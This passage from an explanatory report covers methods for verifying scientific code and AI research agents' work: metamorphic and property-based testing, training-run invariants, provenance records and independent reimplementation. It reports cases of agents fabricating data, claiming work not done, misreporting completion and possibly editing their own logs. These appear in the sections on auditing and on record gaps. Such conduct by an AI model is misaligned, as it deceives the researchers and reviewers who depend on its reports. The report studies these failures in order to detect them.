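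This is a good result, but it comes from a small trial in which the tester knew the program well. The method has also found mistakes that nobody planted. Roache cites a 2001 test that revealed errors in how a radiation program read its input and handled some of its boundary data.

The test can also miss some harmful mistakes. Mousseau, Krueger and Hassan (2019), in *Rigorous Code Verification*, point out that it misses a bug whose error shrinks at the same rate as the method's own. If a bug tripled every error in the correct program's column, the errors would still fall by a factor of four. To catch such a bug, the tester has to calculate how large the error should be on a given grid, not just how fast it should shrink.

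The main drawback is the preparation. The program must accept an arbitrary input term like f, and for realistic equations that term can be very long. Roache quotes a reviewer who considers the derivation difficult and error-prone, but he replies that one manufactured solution can replace about ten simpler test problems. An agent can derive the term with computer algebra, but it should check the generated code. In one case Roache describes, the algebra software wrote its constants in single precision, which spoiled the first round of tests.

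### How the output should change when the input changes

Metamorphic relations can expose a mistake even when the agent knows none of the correct outputs. Take the variance of 2, 4 and 6, for which NumPy returned 2.67 and pandas 4:

- If every value increases by 10, the variance should stay the same. Both libraries pass.
- If every value doubles, the variance should be four times as large. Both pass again.
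- If every value appears twice, the variance of a complete population should stay the same. NumPy still returns 2.67, but the result from pandas falls from 4 to 3.2.

A relation is useful only if the likely wrong answers violate it. Here, only the third relation distinguishes between the two definitions of variance. An agent that wanted the variance of a complete population but had called pandas would have discovered its mistake by checking that relation.

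Several faults in real software violate simple relations between the results of two runs. Raising the limit on the number of results should not change BLAST's best match. The order of the files should not change a calculated chemical shift, and the batch size should not change the average loss that Keras reports. Checking these relations takes about as much work as repeating the same run, but changing the input or a setting can expose a fault that an identical run would repeat.

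One of Gwardys's checks found a bug this way in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used timm library. A classifier should classify each image independently, even when it processes them in batches. The check replaces the first image in a batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for the other images stay the same. With GCViT, they changed. The model cuts each image into windows and gives every window some information about its whole image. With two images of two windows each, the windows were in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, but the code supplied the image information in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, so the middle two windows received information about the wrong image.

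GCViT's outputs had an average size of 0.21, and processing an image in a batch of four instead of alone changed them by up to 0.01. For a standard model of the same general type, the difference was at most 0.0000001. GCViT's loss and accuracy looked normal. An agent that compared GCViT with another model could have got a different score just by changing the batch size.

Rounding complicates these tests too. Low-precision arithmetic made the outputs of another model, LowFormer, depend very slightly on the neighbouring images, and the check raised a false alarm. Gwardys changed the tool to repeat the comparison at higher precision before reporting a failure. This removed the false alarm, but the tool then passed or only warned about three planted bugs whose effects were about as small as the rounding errors.

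### An agent that tested 100 Python packages

A property is a statement that should hold for every valid input. Metamorphic relations are one kind, and others concern a single output, such as "a distance is never negative". In property-based testing, the tester writes a property, and a program generates many inputs and searches for one that violates it. Random inputs often include cases that people forget, such as an empty list or a huge number. Thinking of good properties is the difficult part, and it takes time and knowledge of the code.

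Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave this job to an AI agent. The agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.1. For each module, or part of a package, it did the following:

1. It read the documentation and the source code.
2. It listed properties that the code claims to have, for example that decoding an encoded text returns the original.
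3. It wrote tests with Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, and ran them.
4. If a test failed, it judged whether the code or the test was wrong, and rewrote the test if necessary. If a test passed, it checked that the test was meaningful.
5. It wrote a report on any bug that it considered genuine, with a short program to reproduce it.

The agent tested 933 modules from 100 packages, 30 chosen by hand and 70 drawn at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. It wrote 984 bug reports. This took 137 hours of computing and cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report.

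Two of the researchers read a sample of 50 reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs (plausible range 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the developers. These judgements are uncertain because the two often disagreed before they discussed the reports, with an agreement score of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Maaz and colleagues also had Claude score every report out of 15. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. This small sample suggests that a model can help sort its own bug reports.

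They put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug, which assumes that 56% of all 984 reports are valid. But the 56% comes from a sample of 50 that they drew from the top 80% of reports, as ranked by an earlier version of the scoring. If none of the bottom 20% were valid, the cost would be about $12.40. Neither figure includes the time people need to read the reports, which may well be the larger expense.

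The researchers chose five findings to report to the packages' developers:

| Package | Property | What the agent found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Samples from the Wald distribution are never negative | Some samples are negative | Developers accepted a fix |
| AWS Lambda Powertools | The pieces of a split dictionary add up to the original | The function returns the first piece every time | Developers accepted a fix |
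| tokenizers | A function returns a valid colour code | The code lacks its closing bracket | Developers accepted a fix |
| A CloudFormation plugin | Different inputs get different identifiers | All lists get the same identifier | Researchers submitted a fix |
| python-dateutil | Easter falls on a Sunday | In some years it doesn't, under the Julian calendar | Developers called this intended |

The NumPy bug is the kind that could affect research. The Wald distribution describes, among other things, how long a randomly drifting process takes to reach a threshold, which can't be negative. NumPy's formula subtracted two nearly equal numbers, which left mostly rounding error, and the result sometimes fell below zero. In a simulation that averages a million samples, nobody would notice a few negative ones, but a property-based test can check the sign of every sample.

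The Easter report shows a limit of the method, since the agent had no way to tell a bug from an unusual design. The function returns a date in the Julian calendar, which may not be a Sunday if read as a modern date. The developers agreed that this was confusing. In another false alarm, the agent tested whether the LookupDict class in the requests library behaves like an ordinary Python dictionary, as its name suggests, but the developers had never meant it to. A research agent that only needs to use a function correctly may still benefit from such reports, since misreading an Easter date gives a wrong result whether or not the function has a bug.

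Such an agent can also test just the few functions that its result depends on, instead of whole packages, using the kinds of input it will give them. In this experiment, testing a module took an average of about nine minutes and cost $5.87.

### Rules learned from healthy training runs

Someone has to think of each property, and AI training may have thousands. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool that learns such properties, called invariants, from training runs that worked.

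The paper's main example is BLOOM, a large language model trained on 384 graphics processors for three and a half months. The training software split large layers between processors but kept a full copy of some small ones on each, and these copies should have stayed identical. Because of a bug, the software capped large updates on only the first processor's copy, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers did not notice the problem for ten days.

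TrainCheck learns its rules as follows:

1. It records the function calls and the changes to the model in healthy runs, along with details such as the processor and the training step.
2. It generates candidate rules from five templates, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this call always happens during that one".
3. For each candidate, it separates the recorded cases in which the rule held from those in which it didn't.
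4. It looks for a condition that is true in every case where the rule held and in no case where it failed. If it finds one, it keeps the rule with that condition attached. Otherwise it drops the rule.

The last step let TrainCheck catch the BLOOM bug. The rule "parameters are equal on different processors" failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers are split. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded this one. From a run on just two processors, TrainCheck found that the rule always holds for parameters marked as not split. In a reproduction, the bug took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

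The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the fault taking effect. Tools that monitor the loss or accuracy for odd behaviour detected two. TrainCheck missed an error that stopped training too early, because it doesn't track ordinary Python numbers such as the planned number of steps, and another in the code that saves the model. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs, three of which the developers have fixed.

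On training programs with no known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate was below 2% when the tool had learned from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. But six programs can produce about 3,000 rules, so even a low rate can mean many alarms to check. In one of the new bugs, a model did not learn because the optimiser, which updates the model, held the wrong set of parameters. TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. Another 26 were for not calling a function that this type of model doesn't use, because the rules had come from a very different model. The real alarms mostly pointed to the same fault, which made them easier to recognise.

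Checking 100 selected rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, though one very small model took 1.6 times as long. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours. TrainCheck can't examine code that PyTorch's compiler has optimised. It also stores only a short fingerprint of each table of numbers, so it can detect whether two tables differ but not by how much. A more basic weakness is that the runs it learns from may only appear healthy. If a library bug affects all of them, the faulty behaviour won't violate any of its rules.

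Gwardys's torchtest2 needs no earlier runs. Before training starts, it applies fixed checks to a model and a single batch of data, which typically takes about a second. In tests on 191 models that Gwardys had not used to develop the tool, it detected 78% of the planted bugs. It also reported a failure in 11 of the models when they had no planted bug. Some of those reports were correct, for instance because the model did ignore part of its input.

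Real bugs were much harder to detect. A tool that examines a model before training could detect only three of the 18 publicly available TrainCheck errors. The others were in the training loop, the data loading, the compiler or the transfer of data between processors. In a separate collection from the programming forum Stack Overflow, such a tool could detect three of nine silent bugs. Gwardys could test five of these six detectable bugs, and torchtest2 flagged all five. An agent that writes its own training code can run this kind of quick check first, but it doesn't test most of the toolchain.

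### Answers that are cheaper to check than to compute

Some results are hard to find but easy to check. An agent can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and the solution to an equation by substituting it into the equation.

Multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, is the most useful case because AI models and many simulations spend much of their time on it. For two tables with n rows and n columns each, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check the answer. Suppose a tool reports that A × B = C:

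1. Choose a list r of n random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two final lists differ, C is wrong.

If A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where semicolons separate the rows, the correct product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose the tool instead returns C = [19 22; 43 51]. With r = (1, 1), B × r is (11, 15), and multiplying A by this gives (41, 93). C × r is (41, 94), so the check finds the error. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the check misses the error because the column that contains it is multiplied by zero.

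In exact arithmetic, a round misses an error with a probability of at most 1/2. Each wrong entry in C is multiplied by one number in r. If the rest of r is fixed, changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides by the size of the error, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two choices. After 20 rounds with fresh random numbers, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

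Each round takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, computing the product takes a trillion multiplications, and 20 rounds take 6 billion, or 0.6% as many.

Rounding weakens this guarantee. The agent has to tolerate small differences caused by rounding, so an error below that tolerance can go undetected however many times the check is repeated. Each number in the final lists is also a sum over a whole row of C, so the combined rounding noise of thousands of entries can hide a small error in one of them. The check is therefore good at finding large errors, such as a block of missing values, but poor at finding a slight loss of precision.

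Engineers can also build a similar check into the multiplication by adding a row to A that contains the sum of each column. In the example this row is (4, 6), and multiplying it by B gives (62, 72), which should equal the column sums of C. The faulty C has column sums of 62 and 73, so the error is in the second column. Adding a column of row sums to B places the error in the second row in the same way. Subtracting 1 from the entry in that row and column corrects it. This makes checksums useful against chips that occasionally miscalculate. However, several errors can cancel out in a sum, and fixed checksums lack the protection that random numbers give against this.

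A result can also pass a quick check and still be badly wrong. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. The answer x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001. An agent that checks a solution by putting it back into the equations should also test how much the solution shifts when the inputs change slightly.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

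None of these techniques can detect a program that correctly computes the wrong quantity. Freivalds' test can confirm that C is A × B when the analysis needed B × A. A manufactured solution can show that a program solves the equation for a heated bar, but the equation is incomplete if the real bar also loses heat to the air. An agent that confuses the standard deviation of its data with the uncertainty of their average can write a correct function for the standard deviation, with correct tests, and still report a misleading margin of error.

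Roy describes this as the difference between solving the chosen equations correctly and choosing the correct equations. Engineers call the first verification and the second validation. Validation requires evidence from outside the program, usually measurements. Controls with real data come closest to validation, since they can expose a false assumption about the data. But if an agent misunderstands its task, the tests it writes are likely to contain the same misunderstanding.

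Agreement with measurements can also mislead. Roache points out that a comparison often covers only a summary, such as the total heat flow, which a program with a significant bug can still match. The developers then believe that the experiment has confirmed their model, when it has confirmed the model plus the bug. Other scientists who program the same model correctly will get different results.

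## What does a record of provenance add?

A provenance record describes how a result was produced. It doesn't test anything by itself, but if two results later disagree or someone discovers a fault, it helps an agent work out what happened in a run that finished weeks ago.

### What the record contains

A good record covers everything that could have changed the result.

| What to record | A question it can answer later |
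|---|---|
| A hash of every input and output file | Is this the file that the agent checked? |
| The exact version of the code | Did anyone edit the script between the two runs? |
| All settings, including the defaults | What limit did BLAST apply? |
| Random seeds | Did both models start from the same weights? |
| Versions of the operating system, libraries and compiler | Did the run use the version with the bug? |
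| The machine, down to the core or graphics processor | Did the job run on the defective chip? |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and full replies | How many rows did the database send? |
| Prompts, model versions and responses | Which instruction led to this choice? |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a hash of 64 characters. Identical files have identical hashes, and different files practically never do. Even a tiny change produces a completely different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Comparing two files' hashes therefore shows whether the files differ, but not by how much.

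The last two rows of the table matter most for AI agents, which choose their own next steps. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), the record of a tool call should include the tool, the format it expects, the arguments, the result and whatever later used that result. The later uses are easy to forget, so a log may show that a database returned 1,000 rows without showing that the average in the report came from them.

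*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) shows what a full record can include. Its archive of an example run by an AI assistant contains the input, a list of claims fixed in advance, the raw tool outputs, an event log, the scripts and a list of SHA-256 hashes. Anyone who downloads the archive can recalculate the hashes to check whether a file has changed since the original hashes were recorded.

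### Entities, activities and agents

PROV is a standard for describing provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a data file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity. According to W3C's *PROV Primer*, an agent can be a person, a program or an organisation, so the term is much broader than "research agent".

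Suppose a research agent cleans a table of measurements and then calculates their average. In PROV, the main links are:

- The cleaning run `used` raw.csv and clean.py.
- clean.csv `wasGeneratedBy` the cleaning run.
- The averaging run `used` clean.csv.
- average.json `wasGeneratedBy` the averaging run.
- Both runs `wasAssociatedWith` the research agent.

The links form a graph. Someone who doubts the average can follow them back from average.json to raw.csv, and anyone who finds an error in raw.csv can follow them forward to everything that depends on it.

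### Were the two runs really the same?

An agent can compare the provenance records of two runs before trying to explain a difference in their results. Suppose it changes a model's learning rate and the score rises by 0.4%. If it finds in the records that the second run also used a newer version of PyTorch, it can't yet attribute the increase to the learning rate.

Comparing hashes could also have exposed the mistake behind the two retracted heart-disease papers. An accidental second run had replaced a file that had passed quality checks, so the hash of the file the team analysed would not have matched the hash of the file it had checked. Research papers rarely include this much detail, and chemists who used the faulty NMR script seldom reported even their operating system.

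### Finding the first step that differs

When two runs disagree, hashes of the intermediate files narrow the search. In this hypothetical example, an agent ran the same five-step analysis on two computers and got different results:

| Step | Output hash on computer A | Output hash on computer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Download the records | 9f31c2… | 9f31c2… |
| 2. Remove incomplete records | 4be07a… | 4be07a… |
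| 3. Convert the units | d81e55… | d81e55… |
| 4. Fit a model | 07a9f4… | c3620b… |
| 5. Summarise the fit | 6e1d38… | b25f90… |

The hashes match through step three, so step four received the same data on both computers and the difference arose in that step. The agent can compare the rest of the record for step four. If the script, settings and seed are the same but a library's version differs, the library is the most likely cause.

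Step five may be sound, since its input already differed. To find out, the agent can run step five on both computers with the step-four output from computer A. If the results match, step five adds no difference of its own, at least on that input.

Comparing hashes works badly when harmless differences are common. A file that contains its creation time has a new hash after every run, so the agent has to remove the time before hashing. Rounding noise in the last digit also changes the hash. When two hashes differ, the agent should open the files and check whether the numbers match within a tolerance.

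*File-based localization of numerical perturbations in data analysis pipelines* (Salari, Kiar and colleagues, 2020) presents Spot, a tool that automates this kind of search. Spot intercepts programs' requests to the operating system to work out which process read or wrote which file, so nobody has to alter the analysis programs. It then compares the resulting graphs of processes and files from two computing environments. In the programs that prepare brain scans for the Human Connectome Project, most of the numerical differences came from registration, the step that aligns one image with another.

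### Which results have to be withdrawn?

Once someone finds a fault, the same graph can show what it may have affected. A laboratory that had recorded its BLAST versions could list every DNA search it ran with the 2012 bug and repeat only those. If a processor core turns out to be defective, a record of which core ran each job would save an agent from repeating all its work.

Without such records, people have to estimate how many papers a fault affected, as Nichols did for brain imaging. With a searchable record of each paper's statistical settings, Nichols could have listed the affected papers.

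Errors can also spread when people copy data. *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (2013) examined UniProtKB, a large protein database whose entries include written comments. The database didn't record where each sentence came from, so the study inferred it by tracing identical sentences through old releases. One doubtful sentence about a protein's function had passed from its original entry to another, where it stayed for ten releases, or three years. The study classed 42% of the sentences it analysed as erroneous or inconsistent, but it analysed only selected sentences, so this isn't an error rate for the whole database.

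*Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science* (2025) describes how a recall might work in climate research. An archive retracts a faulty dataset, and the provenance links lead from it to the models trained on it, then to their forecast maps and the papers that contain them. The links identify work that might be wrong, but some conclusions will still hold after the correction.

Old records also need to be kept. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of AI test results, proposes that nobody should edit a record after it is accepted. A correction would be a new record, and the old and new records would link to each other. A retracted record would stay in place with a label and a reason. If records were overwritten or deleted, an agent that had used a faulty version could no longer find out what it had used.

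### Systems built for AI agents

Ordinary provenance software records files and programs but usually not an agent's prompts and decisions. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV model to include them. It records each tool call as an activity linked to its inputs, outputs and any language model calls that informed it. Each model call is linked to its prompt, its response and a description of the model, including its name, provider and temperature. The system can also record which core or graphics processor ran a task.

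Most of the recording happens automatically. A programmer adds one line above each tool's code, and the software then captures the tool's inputs and outputs whenever the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model copies its prompts and responses.

The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a simulation uses sensor data to predict the effects of several control settings, and another program scores them. An AI agent then picks one, taking its earlier choices into account, so a bad choice at layer 2 can affect every later layer. With the graph, an engineer can trace that choice back to the prompt, the scores and the original sensor readings, and forward to the layers it influenced.

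The researchers demonstrated these searches on an imitation of the printer's workflow, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation wasn't finished. They didn't measure how often the records help people find a fault or how much the recording slows the work. Their first version also stores only the agent's name and identifier. The model can store the version of each tool's code, but until the software records it, an engineer can't tell from the graph whether a tool changed halfway through a print.

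*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a later system that starts from the agent's claims. It records sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and builds a graph that connects each conclusion to the files, actions and checks behind it. A reader can select a claim, see whether any test covered it and open the original output. The graph's lowest layer comes from an unaltered copy of the session transcript. A second AI agent adds the layers above, including the links between claims and evidence, so those links are interpretations and may be wrong. The paper demonstrates the system on two sessions but again does not measure whether it helps reviewers find more errors.

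Agents can keep such records on a large scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

### Do records help people find errors?

The best evidence that records help comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, in which Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University studied two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one experiment, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect classifier should have scored only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100%. It had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this.

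The researchers then tested how well a language model could audit such projects for four problems: a poor choice of benchmark, test data leaking into training, misuse of a metric, and reporting only the best of several results. For each one, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem.

| What the auditor could read | Correct verdicts | Problems detected | False alarms in sound projects |
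|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| The paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. Adding the logs and code helped most with leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. But Luo and colleagues had planted many of the problems, especially the leaks, and edited the logs to match, so the logs were guaranteed to contain evidence of them. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of the logs from that of the code.

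The false alarms would be a serious nuisance. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a problem, an auditor with these rates would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 projects that had no problem.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited real output from AutoSOTA, an automated system for improving AI models. They started with 188 repositories, each containing a report and the code behind it, and excluded 92, mostly because a dataset or saved model was unavailable. Without running any code, they found at least one contradiction between the report and the files in 28 of the remaining 96. The most common contradiction, found in ten repositories, was code that differed substantially from the method in the report. In seven, the code leaked test data or labels.

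Running the code was not enough to find these problems. It reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but in eight of those the code contradicted the report. One report credited its improvement to a technique that uses each person's estimated chance of receiving a treatment, but the code used a different technique. Rerunning that code would confirm the score, but a reader would still be wrong about which technique produced it.

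Their automated auditor, ReAgent, found seven of those eight by reading the files. Over all 96 repositories, its accuracy figures imply that it detected 23 of the 28 with a contradiction and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 without one. In another case, a file that should have held a saved model contained a web page, so ReAgent could repeat only part of the work and got a lower score than the one reported. A hash from the original run would have shown whether the agent had used the same file.

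### Linking each number to the right run

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An AI judge with access to the code and logs failed 114 of the 135 submissions on integrity. In 85 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence; in 68, the agent claimed work it had not done; and in 128, the required files or records were inadequate.

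These totals depend on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the submissions with a different model and different software. Twelve passed, compared with six under the original judge.

They also checked numbers from 18 submissions by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Only six were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were there but came from something other than what the submission claimed, such as a different experiment or a single run instead of an average. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra computing work, but in the agent's files that number was a time in seconds.

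Searching the files for each reported number therefore catches very little. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the numbers to make them wrong, 88% still matched something in the files. Their own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around it in the file:

score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|),

where C is the set of words in the paper and E the set in the file. If C has nine words, E has six and they share three, the score is 3/√(12 × 9), or about 0.29. The checker requires at least 0.12, and the real number must also score higher than ten slightly altered versions of it.

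Of the 85 numbers that the checker approved, 78 came from the right result. But it approved only about a third of the properly supported numbers, so a rejection is weak evidence that a number is unsupported. A language model given the same evidence approved far more of the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. An agent could avoid most of this checking by saving a link to the run that produced a number whenever it writes that number into its report.

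### What a record leaves out

A provenance record can be perfect without revealing that the calculation it describes is wrong. A brain-imaging laboratory could have logged every scan, setting and software version and still have got false positives from the faulty assumption about noise. Shen's and Alfaqeeh's groups both warn that a claim can match its files perfectly and still come from a badly designed experiment.

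Records also omit whatever nobody thought to log. A list of files and hashes would not have revealed the fault in the NMR script if the list left out the order in which the script paired the files. Similarly, a log of a wrapper's replies cannot restore fields that the wrapper dropped, such as the original source of the data.

A list of completed work has a similar gap. In one of Lee's examples, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

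That check was the agent's own account of its work, which is weaker evidence than a log the system makes independently. The agent may forget a step or describe what it meant to do. Automatic recorders have gaps too, but different ones:

| Who or what makes the record | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its own summary | Reasons and intentions | Steps it forgot or misreported |
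| Code around each tool, as in PROV-AGENT | Inputs and outputs of those tools | Tools that nobody connected |
| The session transcript, as in LEDGER | Messages, tool calls and replies | Files that a script opened without naming them in its output |
| The operating system, as in Spot | Files that each process read or wrote | Prompts, reasons and anything on a remote server |

Even an automatic log is reliable only if the agent can't change it. Luo's team altered logs to fit the faults they had planted, and an agent with permission to write to its own log could do the same. A separate program should keep the log, or at least a copy of its hashes.

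Calculating a hash takes little compute, but storing the data can take a lot of space. Alfaqeeh and colleagues left out 16 of the 135 submissions because their files exceeded a 10-gigabyte storage limit. An agent can save space by keeping only the hashes of files that it could download or compute again. It should keep the full reply from any database that changes over time, because it can't recover the original data from a hash.

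## How independent is an independent reimplementation?

A provenance record can show which program produced a number, but not whether the program was right. An independent reimplementation can help check this. The agent gives the data and a description of the method to a fresh session that can't see the original code or its output, then compares the results. This works even for a new kind of analysis, for which no second program exists yet.

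A reimplementation is good at exposing coding slips, such as the one that inverted Geoffrey Chang's protein structures, because the second programmer would have to make the same slip to hide it. It can't expose a mistake in the description, or in data and libraries that both programs use. Less obviously, people who have never met often make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of correlated failure

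Suppose each of two programs gives a wrong answer on 5% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25% of inputs. But suppose the second program has a 30% chance of being wrong whenever the first one is. Both are then wrong on

0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015,

or 1.5% of inputs, six times as many.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs wrong | 0.25% of inputs | 1.5% of inputs |
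| Exactly one program wrong | 9.5% of inputs | 7% of inputs |
| Share of the first program's errors that the comparison exposes | 95% | 70% |
| Chance that an answer is wrong although the programs agree | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The last two rows assume that two wrong programs always give the same wrong answer. That is true of a yes-or-no output, but two wrong decimals will often differ, and comparing them then exposes a fault. Even with the correlation, an answer that both programs give is about a third as likely to be wrong as one program's answer alone.

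Errors can be correlated even if the programs have no mistake in common. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program is then wrong on 5% of all inputs, but both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is ten times the 0.25% that would be expected if their errors were independent.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

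In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by running several separately written versions and accepting the majority's output, a technique called N-version programming. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if two programs disagreed. Reliability calculations for such systems often assumed that the versions fail independently.

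*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program, part of an imaginary missile defence system, which reads radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the 241 yes-or-no values in each output with those of a 28th program, which other researchers had run on several million test cases in an earlier experiment.

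The versions were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, and on two inputs eight of them did. To find out how many such cases to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson calculated

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the probability that no version fails on a given input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, if failures are independent. For a million inputs, this predicts about 126 coincident failures, a tenth of the real number. They measured the gap as

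z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where n is the number of inputs and K the number of coincident failures. Chance alone would push z above 2.33 only 1% of the time. It was 100.5.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0° and 0.1° differ by less than 0.000002, so a comparison with limited precision can treat different angles as equal. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also makes a line. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

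About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual slips and leaves the common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, a reimplementation is least effective against the faults that remain after an agent has tested its code.

### Are several versions still worth the cost?

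The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of its inventors, and several of his former students. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had worked too casually, that 200 tests were too few, that the problem was too small, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

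Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their versions had failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a far lower rate than any the UCLA group had published, though Knight and Leveson concede that one of the UCLA experiments may have used unusually hard tests. The UCLA group had counted identical faults rather than coincident failures, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs had also rejected independence. This point is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on which group had the better students.

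Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that Knight and Leveson counted two versions as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it can't produce a result when it needs one. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but a research agent can usually stop and investigate when two versions disagree. Since two different wrong answers would alert the agent to a fault, counts of coincident failures overstate how many faults a comparison would miss.

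The reply also contains evidence that voting helped. A single version failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40. The failure counts of the individual versions suggest that the vote would have failed on only about one in a million if the versions had failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions can usefully improve reliability even if they don't fail independently. The numbers support this, although they don't show that spending the same money on improving one version would have achieved less.

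Tests also cannot establish that two very reliable programs fail independently. If each program fails once in 100,000 runs and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in ten billion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to check that rate. Butler and Finelli of NASA make this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

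### Seismic packages and materials codes

The students' programs had a few hundred lines each. In 1994, Hatton and Andy Roberts published a comparison of much larger programs, commercial packages that process seismic data to map underground rock layers for oil companies. Different companies had written about nine packages from the same published algorithms, and Hatton and Roberts ran them all on the same data with the same settings. The results diverged by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. The differences were not random, and they were much larger than rounding alone would normally produce. The packages had at least failed differently enough that comparing them showed something was wrong.

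Materials scientists have gone further and brought their codes into agreement. Density functional theory calculates a material's properties from the behaviour of its electrons, and many groups have written codes for it. In 2016, a large collaboration compared how 15 codes, in 40 variants, calculate the change in energy with volume for 71 elemental crystals. The newer methods agreed about as closely as precise experiments do, while older ones agreed less well. A 2024 follow-up extended the comparison to 960 crystals and 11 codes, with two especially precise codes as the reference.

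Close agreement of this kind doesn't show that the equations are right, because every code in the 2016 comparison used the same approximation for how electrons interact. Once developers have adjusted their codes to match a reference, the match is no longer independent evidence.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming, since writing N versions costs roughly N times as much as writing one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced that cost and that people have begun to experiment with many versions again.

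Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language (Python, Rust or Pascal). Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

| | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
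| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 126 | 115 |
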